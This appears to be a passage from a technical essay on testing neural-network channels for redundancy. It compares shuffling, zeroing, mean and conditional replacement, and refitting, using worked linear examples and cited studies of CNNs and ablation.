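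The small size of the first-layer filters gives a better reason to expect redundancy in LeNet-5x10, without any experiment. Before the nonlinearity, each first-layer channel is a weighted sum of the 25 pixels in a patch plus a constant. Such sums form a space of only 26 dimensions, so at least 34 of the 60 channels must be exact linear combinations of the other 26. The channels can still be reconstructed after a sigmoid, which is invertible, but a ReLU discards every negative value. Sathish and Sheet may well be right that the wider network is redundant, but their shuffling test would have favoured it whether or not it was. The impulse comparison looks for similar pairs of channels, and channels can be linearly dependent without any two being similar.

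Similar weights are also only one kind of similarity. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) studies the units of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break another model's activations into simpler parts. It distinguishes similarity of weights, of activations and of effects on the output, and proves that the first two can vary independently. Comparing first-layer impulse responses measures similarity of weights, but a redundant channel is defined by its activations, and a shuffling test measures effects on the output. Agreement between the two experiments is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

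### Convolutions in either order

Sathish and Sheet also used impulse responses to explain how redundancy could extend across layers. Their example has two filters, one that blurs an image vertically and one that blurs it horizontally. Applying them in either order gives the same result. A deep network could therefore contain two paths, one with the vertical blur first and the other with the horizontal blur first, that deliver identical activations to a later layer. One of the paths would be redundant even though no layer contained two similar filters. (Within a single path, both blurs are still necessary.)

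The rule is standard for linear systems that treat every position alike. NPTEL's *Properties of LTI Systems*, from an Indian online-course programme, adds that it may fail for other systems, and a convolutional network has nonlinearities between its layers. Take a one-dimensional image, 0 1 0 0, and two filters. The difference filter subtracts from each value its left neighbour, and the sum filter adds the left neighbour. Without a nonlinearity, both orders give 0 1 0 −1. With a ReLU between them, the results differ:

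| Order | After the first filter | After the ReLU | After the second filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, then sum | 0 1 −1 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| Sum, then difference | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 −1 |

The ReLU erases the −1 that the second filter needed. A ReLU would not affect Sathish and Sheet's two blurs, because blurring an image without negative values never produces any. Learned filters usually mix positive and negative weights, so the example is unusually favourable. A sigmoid would alter the result even for the blurs. Pooling between the layers can also make the order matter, and whole layers cannot simply be swapped, because LeNet-5's second layer takes six channels as input and the image has one.

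Nonlinearity also limits what we can learn from an impulse response. In a linear system, the impulse response determines the output for every input. The course slides *Properties of Linear Time-Invariant Systems* give examples of nonlinear systems for which it doesn't. A system that adds each value to its neighbour, one that squares that sum and one that keeps the larger of the two values all output 1, 1 when the input is a single 1. Where two 1s are adjacent, the systems output 2, 4 and 1 respectively. Two second-layer filters could likewise respond identically to one bright pixel but differently to a handwritten seven.

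### What the experiment left untested

Sathish and Sheet used one small dataset, on which LeNet-5 has nearly perfect accuracy. If the correct digit's score exceeded the other nine by a larger margin in LeNet-5x10 than in LeNet-5, the wider network's accuracy would have fallen less under shuffling for a reason unrelated to duplicate channels.

The researchers shuffled only the first layer's output. They report no repeated training runs, so the comparison may partly reflect chance differences between two trained networks. They were looking for redundancy across depth, but their correlation tables compare filters only within the same layer. The second-layer responses do pass through the first layer, but a high correlation between them can come either from two similar second-layer filters or from different filters that happen to produce the same result when combined with the first layer.

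Sathish and Sheet also said in their introduction that they had empirical evidence that pruning layer by layer fails to remove redundancy. But they did not delete any filters in either experiment, so they did not test how well any pruning method works.

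## Shuffling compared with zeroing, averaging and conditional replacement

Instead of shuffling a channel, Sathish and Sheet could have set it to zero, held it at its average value, or deleted it and retrained the rest of the network. The measured effects of these treatments can differ by a factor of a hundred for the same channel. Statisticians have studied most of them as ways to measure an input's importance to a model. Shuffling a channel across samples applies one of their measures, permutation importance, to a hidden channel.

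### Permutation importance for a hidden channel

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. It works for any model, as Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, point out. To apply it to a hidden channel, one treats the later layers as the model and the channels as its inputs:

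1. Run the network on the test images, store all the channels of the chosen layer and record the accuracy.
2. Draw a random permutation of the images and give each image another image's version of channel $k$.
3. Run the later layers on the altered activations and record the accuracy again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new permutations, $R$ times in all, and average the results.

The importance of the channel is then

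$$PI_k = \mathrm{Acc} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathrm{Acc}_k^{(r)}.$$

Repeating the shuffle averages out the randomness of individual permutations, but it can't make up for a small test set. If a channel matters only for an unusual way of writing a seven, and no test digit is written that way, the channel will still score zero after a thousand permutations.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this procedure inside image classifiers, with 100 permutations per score. Their networks divide an image's features into two groups. One group predicts named concepts, such as "tops" or "shoes", and the other, the side-channel, carries whatever else helps to classify the image. (A "channel" in their sense is a whole group of units, not a feature map.) They shuffled each group across the test images and also trained networks without a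 side-channel, so one can compare the two losses of accuracy:

| Images | Accuracy with side-channel | Loss when side-channel is shuffled | Loss when trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 8 concepts | 92.4% | 35 points | 35.3 points |
| Clothing, 11 concepts | 92.4% | 3 points | 0.1 points |
| Birds | 72.9% | 1 point | 1.8 points |
| Faces | 80.9% | 1 point | 0.2 points |

With eight concepts, a T-shirt and a pullover have the same description. Only the side-channel can distinguish them, so shuffling it and training without it reduce accuracy by the same amount. The three extra concepts in the second row distinguish the two garments. The network still uses its side-channel somewhat, but a network trained without one is almost as accurate. The results for birds show the opposite pattern, perhaps because the side-channel also makes training easier, as Kalampalikis and colleagues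 suggest.

These scores are not shares of a total, because the classifier often needs both groups to get an image right, and such images count towards both scores. For clothing with eight concepts, shuffling the concept group lowered accuracy by 59 points and shuffling the side-channel lowered it by 35. These drops add up to 94 points, but accuracy before shuffling was only 82 points above the 10% expected from guessing.

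### The cost of each replacement in a linear layer

Suppose a later layer computes $y = wx$ plus the contributions of other channels, where $x$ is the value of the channel under test. Replacing $x$ with $\tilde x$ changes the output by $w(\tilde x - x)$. If $x$ has mean $\mu$ over the images, the average squared change is

$$\text{zero: } w^2(\operatorname{Var}x+\mu^2),\qquad \text{mean: } w^2\operatorname{Var}x,\qquad \text{shuffled value: } 2w^2\operatorname{Var}x.$$

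The first formula holds because the average of $x^2$ is the variance plus the squared mean, and the second is the definition of variance. In the third, the new value comes from an unrelated image and varies just as much as the old one, so the two variances add. Half of the shuffle's cost therefore comes from losing the right value and half from inserting a wrong one. (For a convolution, the same formulas apply to the channel's whole contribution, after the filter has combined neighbouring values.)

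Hooker and Mentch prove the shuffling formula for linear models fitted by least squares, using the rise in squared error instead of the change in output. The two are equal for these models because the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the inputs.

Since a shuffle always costs twice as much as the mean in this setting, both rank channels in the same order. Zeroing may not. With a weight of 1, the costs for three invented channels are:

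| Channel | Zero | Mean | Shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 0.5 | 4.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The last channel carries no information about the image, and adding 3 to the next layer's bias would replace it, yet zeroing makes it look like the most important of the three. This matters for the textbook LeNet-5, whose sigmoid outputs are always positive. If they average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean squared change in a channel is 0.29 when it is zeroed and 0.08 when it is shuffled. For a ReLU applied to standard normal inputs, shuffling is the harsher test, with a mean squared change of 0.68 against 0.5 for zeroing.

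None of the three formulas mentions the other channels. Deletion followed by refitting is different, because the remaining weights can adjust. Let $R^2$ be the share of the channel's variance that a linear prediction from the other channels explains. Refitting can add the predictable part of $x$ to the other channels' weights, so the output loses only the unpredictable remainder:

$$\text{deletion with refitting: } w^2(1-R^2)\operatorname{Var}x.$$

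*Conditional replacement* also takes the other channels into account, but without refitting. It draws the new value from those that could occur alongside the image's other channel values. In the linear case, the expected squared change in the output is $2w^2(1-R^2)\operatorname{Var}x$. The factor of 2 arises as before, but now only the part of $x$ that the other channels can't predict changes.

### Two channels that nearly agree

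Suppose two channels each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.99, and the output is their sum, $y = x_1 + x_2$. Channel 1 then predicts about 98% of the variance of channel 2 ($R^2 = 0.99^2 = 0.9801$).

| Treatment of channel 2 | Average squared change in output |
|---|---|
| Shuffle across images | 2 |
| Set to zero or to the mean | 1 |
| Conditional replacement | 0.04 |
| Delete, then refit the weight on channel 1 | 0.02 |

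Refitting raises the weight on channel 1 from 1 to 1.99, because the best prediction of $x_2$ is $0.99x_1$. The loss after refitting is only half a percent of the output's variance, which is 3.98, whereas shuffling produces an error half as large as that variance. Shuffling measures how much the present network uses the channel, not the channel's replaceability, which is how much of its contribution the other channels could supply.

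The shuffling score also depends on which of many equally good networks training happens to produce. A model that computes $ax_1 + (2-a)x_2$ differs from $x_1 + x_2$ by a mean squared error of only $0.02(a-1)^2$. The models with $a = 2$ and $a = 0$ therefore both have an error of 0.02, but the first ignores channel 2, so shuffling that channel gives a score of 0, while the second relies on channel 2 alone and gets a score of 8.

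Fisher, Rudin and Dominici developed this idea in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018). They simulated 300 data points with two features and looked for the well-fitting classifiers that relied least and most on the first feature. They call this range *model class reliance* and distinguish it from the reliance of a single fixed model and from the result of refitting without the feature. In the example, a score of 0 or 8 describes one set of weights and doesn't measure how much information channel 2 adds to channel 1.

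### Combinations that never occur

Hooker and Mentch also object that if a model's inputs include gender and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data contains no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them depend on how it extrapolates.

The two correlated channels have the same problem. On real images, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.14, and shuffling raises it to 1.41. If the values are normally distributed, 76% of the shuffled pairs differ by more than three times the original standard deviation, compared with 0.3% of real pairs.

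The odd pairs of values that shuffling creates do no more damage in a linear layer than the formula predicts, but a nonlinear layer may respond to them unpredictably. Suppose a unit in a nonlinear layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$. It is active for about one real image in 5,000, so training has hardly any influence on its outgoing weights. After the shuffle it is active for 36% of the images, and those almost untrained weights then affect the output.

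To see how much this matters, Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a known formula. The target was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The weights were 1 for the first five features, 0 for the sixth, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for the other four. All features were independent except the first two, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. Hooker and Mentch then fitted linear models, random forests and small neural networks to 2,000 data points at a time.

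When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the ranking stayed correct for the linear models, but the forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair too high, often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. Hooker and Mentch conclude that the problem occurs only when features are correlated and the model is flexible.

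In a simpler simulation, the target depended only on the first of two correlated features. Near the data, the random forests mostly ignored the second feature. Far from the data, their predictions depended on both features, and shuffling moved many points there, so the second feature appeared important. Neural networks had a different problem. When 100 of them were trained on data of the same kind, their predictions differed more from one another the farther a point was from the data.

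The effect on neural networks may be avoidable. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026). Shuffling again exaggerated the linked pair's importance in random forests, but in neural networks the scores stayed close to those for independent features. The networks' average squared error was about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise, so they had learned the formula almost perfectly and probably extrapolated it correctly. An image classifier has no simple formula to learn, so its later layers may not extrapolate as well.

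Zeroing and averaging also create unfamiliar combinations of channel values. If channel 2 of the correlated pair is held at its mean while channel 1 varies, the standard deviation of their difference is 1, still seven times its original value.

### Keeping the replacement realistic

Hooker and Mentch recommend four alternatives: keeping the model and replacing the feature conditionally, or training a new model on data in which the feature is missing, shuffled or conditionally replaced. Shuffling before retraining keeps the number of inputs the same, which makes the old and new models easier to compare. In their simulations, all four methods ranked the features in the same order, and the linked pair of features became less important as their correlation rose.

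The choice also affected feature rankings on real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high in the standard permutation test for random forests but low when they shuffled it and retrained the model.

These alternatives take more computation than shuffling. Testing the 60 first-layer channels of LeNet-5x10 by retraining would take 60 training runs, though refitting only the next layer would take less computation. In the title of the 2021 journal version, Hooker and Mentch, now writing with Zhou, state that variable importance "requires at least one more model". For conditional replacement, the additional model predicts the channel from the others.

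A simple version of conditional replacement shuffles only the prediction errors between images. Suppose the correlated channels have values of 2 and 2.1 for some image. The prediction for channel 2 is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the error is 0.12. If the shuffle replaces it with an error of −0.05 from another image, the new value is 1.98 − 0.05 = 1.93. An unrestricted shuffle might have paired the 2 in channel 1 with a value of −1 in channel 2.

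This method can still produce impossible values. When Borgonovo and colleagues applied it to two features that always lie between 0 and 1, some of the new points fell outside that range. They therefore propose converting each feature to a normal distribution by rank, shuffling the remainders on that scale and converting the results back. They prove that the new points follow the same distribution as the original data if the features' dependence follows a Gaussian copula. The activations of a ReLU channel fit this assumption poorly, because so many are exactly zero and share a rank.

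With these restricted shuffles, the linked pair's correct score in the ten-feature simulation falls from 0.167 when the features are independent to 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9. The estimates for neural networks and linear models were close to the correct score, while those for random forests varied more.

Borgonovo and colleagues also tested a regression model that predicts house prices in the Boston area and includes products of pairs of features. Always guessing the average price would give a squared error of about 84, the variance of the prices. Shuffling the feature for residential zoning raised the model's squared error by about 220, so the model did far worse on the shuffled data than that guess. Their restricted shuffle raised it by 0.72, and another method, which replaces the feature with an artificial copy designed to keep its relation to the others, raised it by 54. Both methods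 are supposed to respect the dependence between features, yet their results differ by a factor of 75, so the reliability of a conditional score is limited by that of the model that generates the replacements.

### Questions about the network as it is

Unrestricted shuffling is still a valid test of whether a model depends on a feature. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a theorem of Verdinelli and Wasserman that the average squared change in output under an unrestricted shuffle is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the feature. Conditional replacement lacks this property. In the three-channel example at the start, channel 2 was an exact copy of channel 1 with a weight of −4. Given the value of channel 1, channel 2 can only take that same value, so conditional replacement changes nothing and gives a score of zero, even though the network depends heavily on channel 2.

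The theorem covers dependence at any combination of values the shuffle can produce, including combinations that no real image produces. The ReLU unit that is active for one image in 5,000 could raise a channel's score considerably, though it hardly ever affects a real prediction. The theorem also applies to the network's exact output, so a shuffle that leaves accuracy unchanged does not prove that the network ignores the channel.

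The right test depends on the experiment's purpose. Zeroing suits someone who plans to delete a channel and leave all the other weights unchanged, because it has the same effect as the deletion. Shuffling imitates a fault in which a damaged component might feed the network data from the wrong image. Someone who can retrain the network afterwards needs an estimate that includes the other channels.

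### Zeroing in image networks

Researchers who study image networks have often preferred zeroing. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues zeroed increasing numbers of units or whole feature maps and measured the drop in accuracy. Networks that had memorised randomly labelled images lost accuracy after fewer ablations than networks trained on correct labels.

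They also found that in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting feature maps to zero did less damage than setting them to their mean, the opposite of what the linear formulas predict. A plausible reason is that zero is a common value after a ReLU. In the layer that Agrawal and colleagues examined, about 72% of the activations were zero. A map held at its average everywhere may be unlike anything the next layer received during training.

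In *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) search for the constant that gives the lowest average loss rather than choosing one by convention, so a large effect can't be the result of an unlucky choice. For the linear output above, the best constant is the mean. In a nonlinear network, it may be zero or another value. Using the best constant still leaves the other weights unchanged, so ablating channel 2 in the correlated pair still increases the loss by 1.

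Researchers who study language models also use *resampling ablation*, which, like the across-sample shuffle, takes the replacement from another input. This avoids unfamiliar constants but inserts wrong information. For example, when the network processes a picture of a seven, the next layer may receive one channel that indicates a three. If both resampling and the best constant do little harm, the result does not depend on the peculiarities of either method.

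### Random channels as a control

Any replacement method needs a control, because disturbing many channels at once may damage the network regardless of what those channels do. Applying the same replacement to randomly chosen channels estimates how much.

Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, used such a control on an image generator trained to remove noise from photographs of churches. They gave it 35 images containing a colour illusion, in which two identical patches look different because of their surroundings. The network's average activations also differed between the two patches, and they used this difference as the illusion signal.

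In one layer, 140 of 512 channels responded clearly differently to the two patches. Zeroing all 140 reduced the illusion signal in a nearby later layer by 43.8%. Because this removed more than a quarter of the layer, the researchers also zeroed 500 random sets of 140 channels, which reduced the signal by 4.7% on average. For 95% of these sets, the effect was between a 21.4% increase and a 28.2% reduction. The reported p-value of 0.008 corresponds to about four of the 500 random sets matching the effect of the chosen one.

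Ranka and Chopra state that the chosen channels had 8.3 times the average effect of random ones, but 43.8 divided by 4.7 is 9.3. The 8.3 ratio and their z-score of 2.70 both imply an effect of about 39% for the chosen channels, so the control may have used a slightly different estimate.

A more serious problem is that the 140 channels were chosen using the same 35 images on which the effect was measured. When channels were instead chosen on 34 images and tested on the remaining one, the median reduction was 21.8%, which is within the range of the random sets. The comparison isn't exact, because a median of 35 single-image results behaves differently from a figure for all 35 images together. A fairer control would repeat the selection after swapping the labels of the two patches at random in each image, then zero the channels that appear most sensitive.

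Matching the number of channels may not be enough either. According to the linear formulas, the damage from replacing a channel grows with its variance and outgoing weight, and for zeroing also with its mean. Channels that respond strongly to a patch may have larger activations. Comparing them with random sets matched for variance and mean would show whether replacing the chosen channels does more damage than replacing others of the same strength.

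The natural comparison for a single channel is with every other channel in its layer. LeNet-5 has six channels in its first layer, so any given channel has a one-in-six chance of ranking as the most damaging by luck, and rank alone is weak evidence. With 60 channels, the chance falls to one in 60.

Ranka and Chopra's work also shows why a control is needed when a replacement has no effect. They inserted activations from an illusion image into the processing of a matched image without the illusion, and the generated pixels hardly changed. The pixels also hardly changed when they inserted an artificial brightness increase in the same way. They acknowledge that a single step of the generator does not pass on any inserted difference, so the test provides little evidence about the illusion. A shuffling test can include a similar control by shuffling a channel known to be necessary, or all the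 channels at once. If that doesn't change the measured output, the measurement is too insensitive to show whether any other channel matters.

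## Why a harmless shuffle does not prove that a channel is redundant

Suppose an experimenter has checked that the measurement is sensitive enough, and shuffling channel $k$ across images still changes hardly anything. Calling the channel redundant then takes three claims, each of which is supposed to follow from the one before:

1. Shuffling channel $k$ hardly changes the measured output.
2. The network does not need channel $k$.
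3. Channel $k$ duplicates what other channels carry.

A network may need a channel even if shuffling it looks harmless. The shuffle may affect only a few images, which barely changes the average, or other channels may compensate for the loss only while they are intact. The channel may also be constant, like the earlier one that always equals 3, so shuffling leaves it unchanged even though the next layer depends on its value. A harmless shuffle also doesn't show that a channel duplicates others, because the next layer may simply not use it.

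### Copies, ignored channels and opposed weights

Casper and colleagues start from a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activations $u$ and outgoing weights $w$, so that its output is $w^{\top}u$. They then double the width of that layer in three ways, none of which changes the output:

- The extra units copy the old ones and have outgoing weights of zero. The layer is $[u, u]$ and the weights are $[w, 0]$.
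- The extra units are unrelated to the old ones and to each other, and again have weights of zero. The layer is $[u, v]$ and the weights are $[w, 0]$.
- The extra units are copies, and the two halves have large weights of opposite sign, $[\tfrac{w}{2}+\eta,\ \tfrac{w}{2}-\eta]$, where $\eta$ is a large constant. The $\eta$ terms cancel as long as both copies are present.

Take a single channel $u$ with mean 0, variance 1 and $w = 1$, and let $\eta$ be 10. In a linear layer, shuffling a channel costs twice its variance times its squared weight, which gives these effects for the added channel:

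| Layer | Weights | Added channel redundant? | Removable? | Effect of shuffling it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ and a copy | 1 and 0 | yes | yes | 0 |
| $u$ and an unrelated $v$ | 1 and 0 | no | yes | 0 |
| $u$ and a copy | 10.5 and −9.5 | yes | no | 180.5 |

An ignored copy and an ignored unrelated channel both score 0, so the score doesn't show whether the added channel is redundant. A copy that the network uses is just as redundant as an ignored one, but it scores 180.5, in a network whose output has a variance of only 1. Even in the first row, the test misses half of the redundancy, because shuffling the original $u$ scores 2 although $u$ could be reconstructed from its ignored copy.

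Ordinary training can produce something close to these large opposed weights. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained small fully connected networks to fit curves and surfaces. The "channels" of the title are long valleys in the training loss, not feature maps. In a substantial share of runs, the incoming weights of two neurons drew ever closer together while their outgoing weights grew in opposite directions. Martinelli and colleagues expect the same to happen between channels in convolutional layers, but have not yet measured how often it does.

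Such a pair is useful because its members are not quite identical. Suppose the two activations are $s + 0.01d$ and $s - 0.01d$, where $s$ and $d$ are independent with variance 1, and the weights are 50.5 and −49.5. The output is then $s + d$, so the large weights turn the small difference between the activations into half of the output's variance. Either activation predicts 99.96% of the other's variance, but deleting one and refitting the weight on the other still removes about half of the output's variance, because the next layer multiplies the small prediction error by about 50.

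### Ten harmless channels that are essential together

Identical channels can also contribute equally to the output. Let $m$ channels all equal $x$, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let each have a weight of $1/m$, so that the output is $x$. Shuffling one channel changes the output by $(x' - x)/m$, where $x'$ is the channel's value on an unrelated image. The average squared change is $2/m^2$, or 0.02 for ten channels, so a test that shuffles one channel at a time would classify all ten as redundant.

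If the experimenter shuffles all $m$ channels with the same permutation, each image receives another image's output, and the mean squared error is 2. If each channel gets its own permutation, the output is an average of $m$ unrelated values. This average has variance $1/m$ and is unrelated to the correct $x$, so the mean squared error is $1 + 1/m$, or 1.1 for ten channels.

| Channels shuffled, of 10 | Sum of the single effects | Same permutation | Separate permutations |
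|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.10 |

For any group $G$ of channels in a linear layer, the costs are

$$\text{same: } 2\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_{j\in G} w_j x_j\Big),\qquad \text{separate: } \operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_{j\in G} w_j x_j\Big)+\sum_{j\in G} w_j^2\operatorname{Var}x_j.$$

The choice between separate and shared permutations matters most when the copies have opposed weights. With weights of 10.5 and −9.5, separate permutations raise the loss by 201.5, because the large terms no longer cancel. A shared permutation raises it by 2, which is the pair's contribution as a unit. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) uses the shared version for ordinary input features to preserve the dependencies within the group. A shared permutation is also the better default for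 channels, because separate permutations add combinations within the group that no real image produces.

A related dilution occurs with input features. In a simulation in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025), the target depended on only one of two perfectly correlated features, but each feature received half of the pair's importance. The total for the pair stayed constant whatever the correlation. (Squared costs shrink faster: either of two equal copies scores a quarter of the pair's cost.)

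In the linear example, shuffling ten copies together has ten times the summed effect of shuffling each alone, whereas for ten unrelated channels the joint effect would exactly equal the sum. This ratio is not a direct measure of overlap when the effect is measured by accuracy, because a prediction flips only when the accumulated error exceeds its margin. Several small disturbances can therefore flip a label together when none would do so alone, even if the channels share no information.

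Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, controlled for the margin effect in an image classifier that combines attention with state-space layers, another way of passing information between parts of an image. Replacing the output of one block at a time with its average lowered accuracy by a mean of 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points per block, depending on the size of the model. Replacing all the blocks of one type together lowered it by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single-block losses. For comparison, they added disturbances of the same size with the channels in random order. The losses from these compounded much less, so the margin effect alone does not explain the excess.

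For pairs of neighbouring blocks, though, control disturbances that kept their alignment with each other reproduced most of the compounding. The blocks' computations had a clear effect only in larger groups. A block also contains many channels, and the network is not purely convolutional, so the result supports testing groups but does not show how large they should be in an ordinary convolutional network.

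### Choosing which groups to shuffle

The first layer of LeNet-5 has six channels, which form 63 possible groups, few enough to test them all. The 60 channels of LeNet-5x10 form about $10^{18}$ groups, which would take more than 30 million years to test at a thousand per second. Stopping at pairs is feasible but misses the ten copies above, because shuffling two of them reduces performance by only 0.08.

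Better search algorithms do not remove the difficulty in general. Casper and colleagues note that it is NP-hard to find a combination of units whose removal leaves a given share of labels unchanged, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of units. Sharma (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, proved that finding the vital neurons in a neural circuit, or the smallest set that suffices for a behaviour, is PSPACE-hard, which is at least as hard and probably harder. Both results concern the worst case, and a particular layer may be easy.

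Casper and colleagues therefore zeroed random groups of increasing size and plotted the share of labels that stayed the same. One can do the same with shuffles. Such a curve estimates how well the network tolerates losing a typical 10% or 50% of its units. It does not identify the largest group that could be removed or the smallest that must be kept. If two of 60 channels can each compensate for losing the other, a random group of six contains both less than 1% of the time, so the effect of losing both barely changes the average.

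In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) show how much tests on random groups of units can miss. They used AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. For each kind of place, they removed units from the fifth convolutional layer one at a time, always choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. The class lost about 28% of its accuracy after five removals and more than 40% after ten, while removing the same number of random units had almost no effect. This greedy search takes little computation, but it can miss two channels that back each other up, because removing either one alone does no damage.

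### Width and redundancy in trained networks

Whether trained networks contain copies, ignored channels or both is an empirical question, and Casper and colleagues studied it by varying width. They trained a small AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs. They also trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial data. Each network came in several widths, from a quarter of the standard number of units per layer to four times that number. (The two widest versions of Inception-v3 did not fit their hardware, so there they widened a single layer instead.)

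To count removable units, they read from the ablation curve how many random units they could zero before 20% of the labels changed. To count redundant units, they used the principal component analysis described earlier, allowing 5% of the variance to go unexplained. They then computed the factor by which each count grew when the width doubled. A factor of 2 means the share of such units stayed the same, as we should expect in untrained networks.

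The factor exceeded 2 for both counts, except for redundancy in Inception-v3 and removability in ResNet56 when it had to memorise random labels. A factor above 2 is possible even when most of the added units are not superfluous. For example, if 10 of 100 units are removable and the factor is 2.5, the doubled network has 25 removable units and 175 others, so 85 of the 100 new units are not removable. The number of other units also kept growing in all the networks.

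The most informative comparison for shuffling tests comes from Casper and colleagues, who trained AlexNets that differed only in the spread of their random initial weights. With Glorot initialization, a common method, wider networks better tolerated the loss of a given share of units, while correlations between units rose only slightly. With He initialization, which usually starts from larger weights, the correlations rose strongly with width, but tolerance did not reliably improve. Removing units at random would therefore have missed much of the redundancy that extra width added to the He networks.

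When removable units in convolutional layers were counted, each position of a feature map was treated as a separate unit, whereas redundancy was measured with the whole map as the unit. Losing scattered positions is milder than losing a whole channel, so the removability results do not show that whole channels could be removed.

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) studied the last hidden layer of Wide-ResNet-28 networks, where each unit is the average of one channel. They kept a random subset of these units and set the rest to zero, without retraining. For CIFAR-10, about 100 of the 512 units were enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly. For CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, about 200 of 1,024 were enough.

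They also checked for redundancy directly and found that a linear combination of the units in such a subset reconstructed the whole layer almost perfectly, with remaining errors that behaved like independent noise. This is the example of ten copies on a larger scale, except that each copy is a group of units. Any one of the 512 channels matters very little, and a random four-fifths of them can be removed with hardly any loss on the training images, but the network cannot classify anything without the layer.

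The surplus units did help on new images, because the extra groups average out one another's noise. The gap between a subset's error and the error of a large ensemble of networks shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the subset's size, so keeping 128 units instead of 512 would roughly double the gap. Units can therefore be redundant, in the sense that they can be reconstructed almost perfectly, and still be useful.

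The two teams disagree about the effect of weight decay, a form of regularization that penalises large weights. Doimo and colleagues found these interchangeable groups only in networks trained with weight decay, and only once the training error had reached zero. Casper and colleagues found that weight decay had a modest effect on their counts. Both may be right, since Doimo's team looked for interchangeable groups in the last layer and Casper's averaged counts over all layers. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that overlap shifts with depth, from single duplicates to overlap spread over many channels. If so, comparing channels in pairs would work worst in the deeper layers.

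### Damage that an average hides

A channel can matter a great deal to a few images. When Zhou and colleagues removed a unit of AlexNet that responds to beds, accuracy over all 365 kinds of places fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. A 50-point drop in one of 365 equally sized classes lowers the average by only 0.14 points.

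For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10%. Part of this must be chance, because the worst of 365 noisy results will show a large drop anyway. If removing a unit randomly flipped 5% of the predictions from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, the worst class would typically lose 6 or 7 points, with 200 images per class. But chance does not explain a drop of 50 points, and the classes with the largest drops were the ones where beds or waterfalls appear.

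Zhou and colleagues removed units instead of shuffling them, but an across-sample shuffle would hide the damage in much the same way. If a channel is active for every waterfall image and no others, the shuffle takes the signal away from nearly all the waterfall images and gives it to an equal number of other images. That affects about 2 images in 365, so overall accuracy can't fall by more than 0.55 points even if the network misclassifies all of them.

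Overall accuracy can also hide damage when gains offset losses. In one case in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), removing a single unit of a small fully connected network lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on one class by 5.7%. A shuffle that makes 4% of the predictions wrong and corrects another 4% leaves accuracy unchanged, although at least 8% of the predicted labels have changed. Counting changed labels for each class reveals both the differences between classes and the changes that cancel out, and it requires no extra runs of the network.

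### Compensation by later layers

The layers after the shuffled channel can also reduce the damage. In language models, researchers have repeatedly found that when they remove a component, later components change their contributions and much of the behaviour survives. They call this self-repair and usually describe it as backups switching on when the original fails.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later units do not switch on when earlier neurons are disrupted. They asked four language models whether simple statements were true, and found one or two core neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then gradually weakened and finally reversed the signal from these neurons while measuring the contributions of later units. Within the signal's normal range, most of those contributions changed linearly. Of 81 later units,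 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were *counterweights*, which pull against the core neurons in the undisturbed model and pull less as the signal weakens. This ratio is not typical of whole models, because the team had picked units with a recognisable link to words for truth and falsehood.

Suppose a channel adds 10 to the score for "seven", and a later unit subtracts 0.9 for every 1 that the channel adds. Removing the channel lowers the score by only 1, even though the channel adds a lot and no other channel holds a copy of it. The channel can still be removed with little effect on the score, because the later unit is a fixed part of the network and will respond the same way after a permanent deletion.

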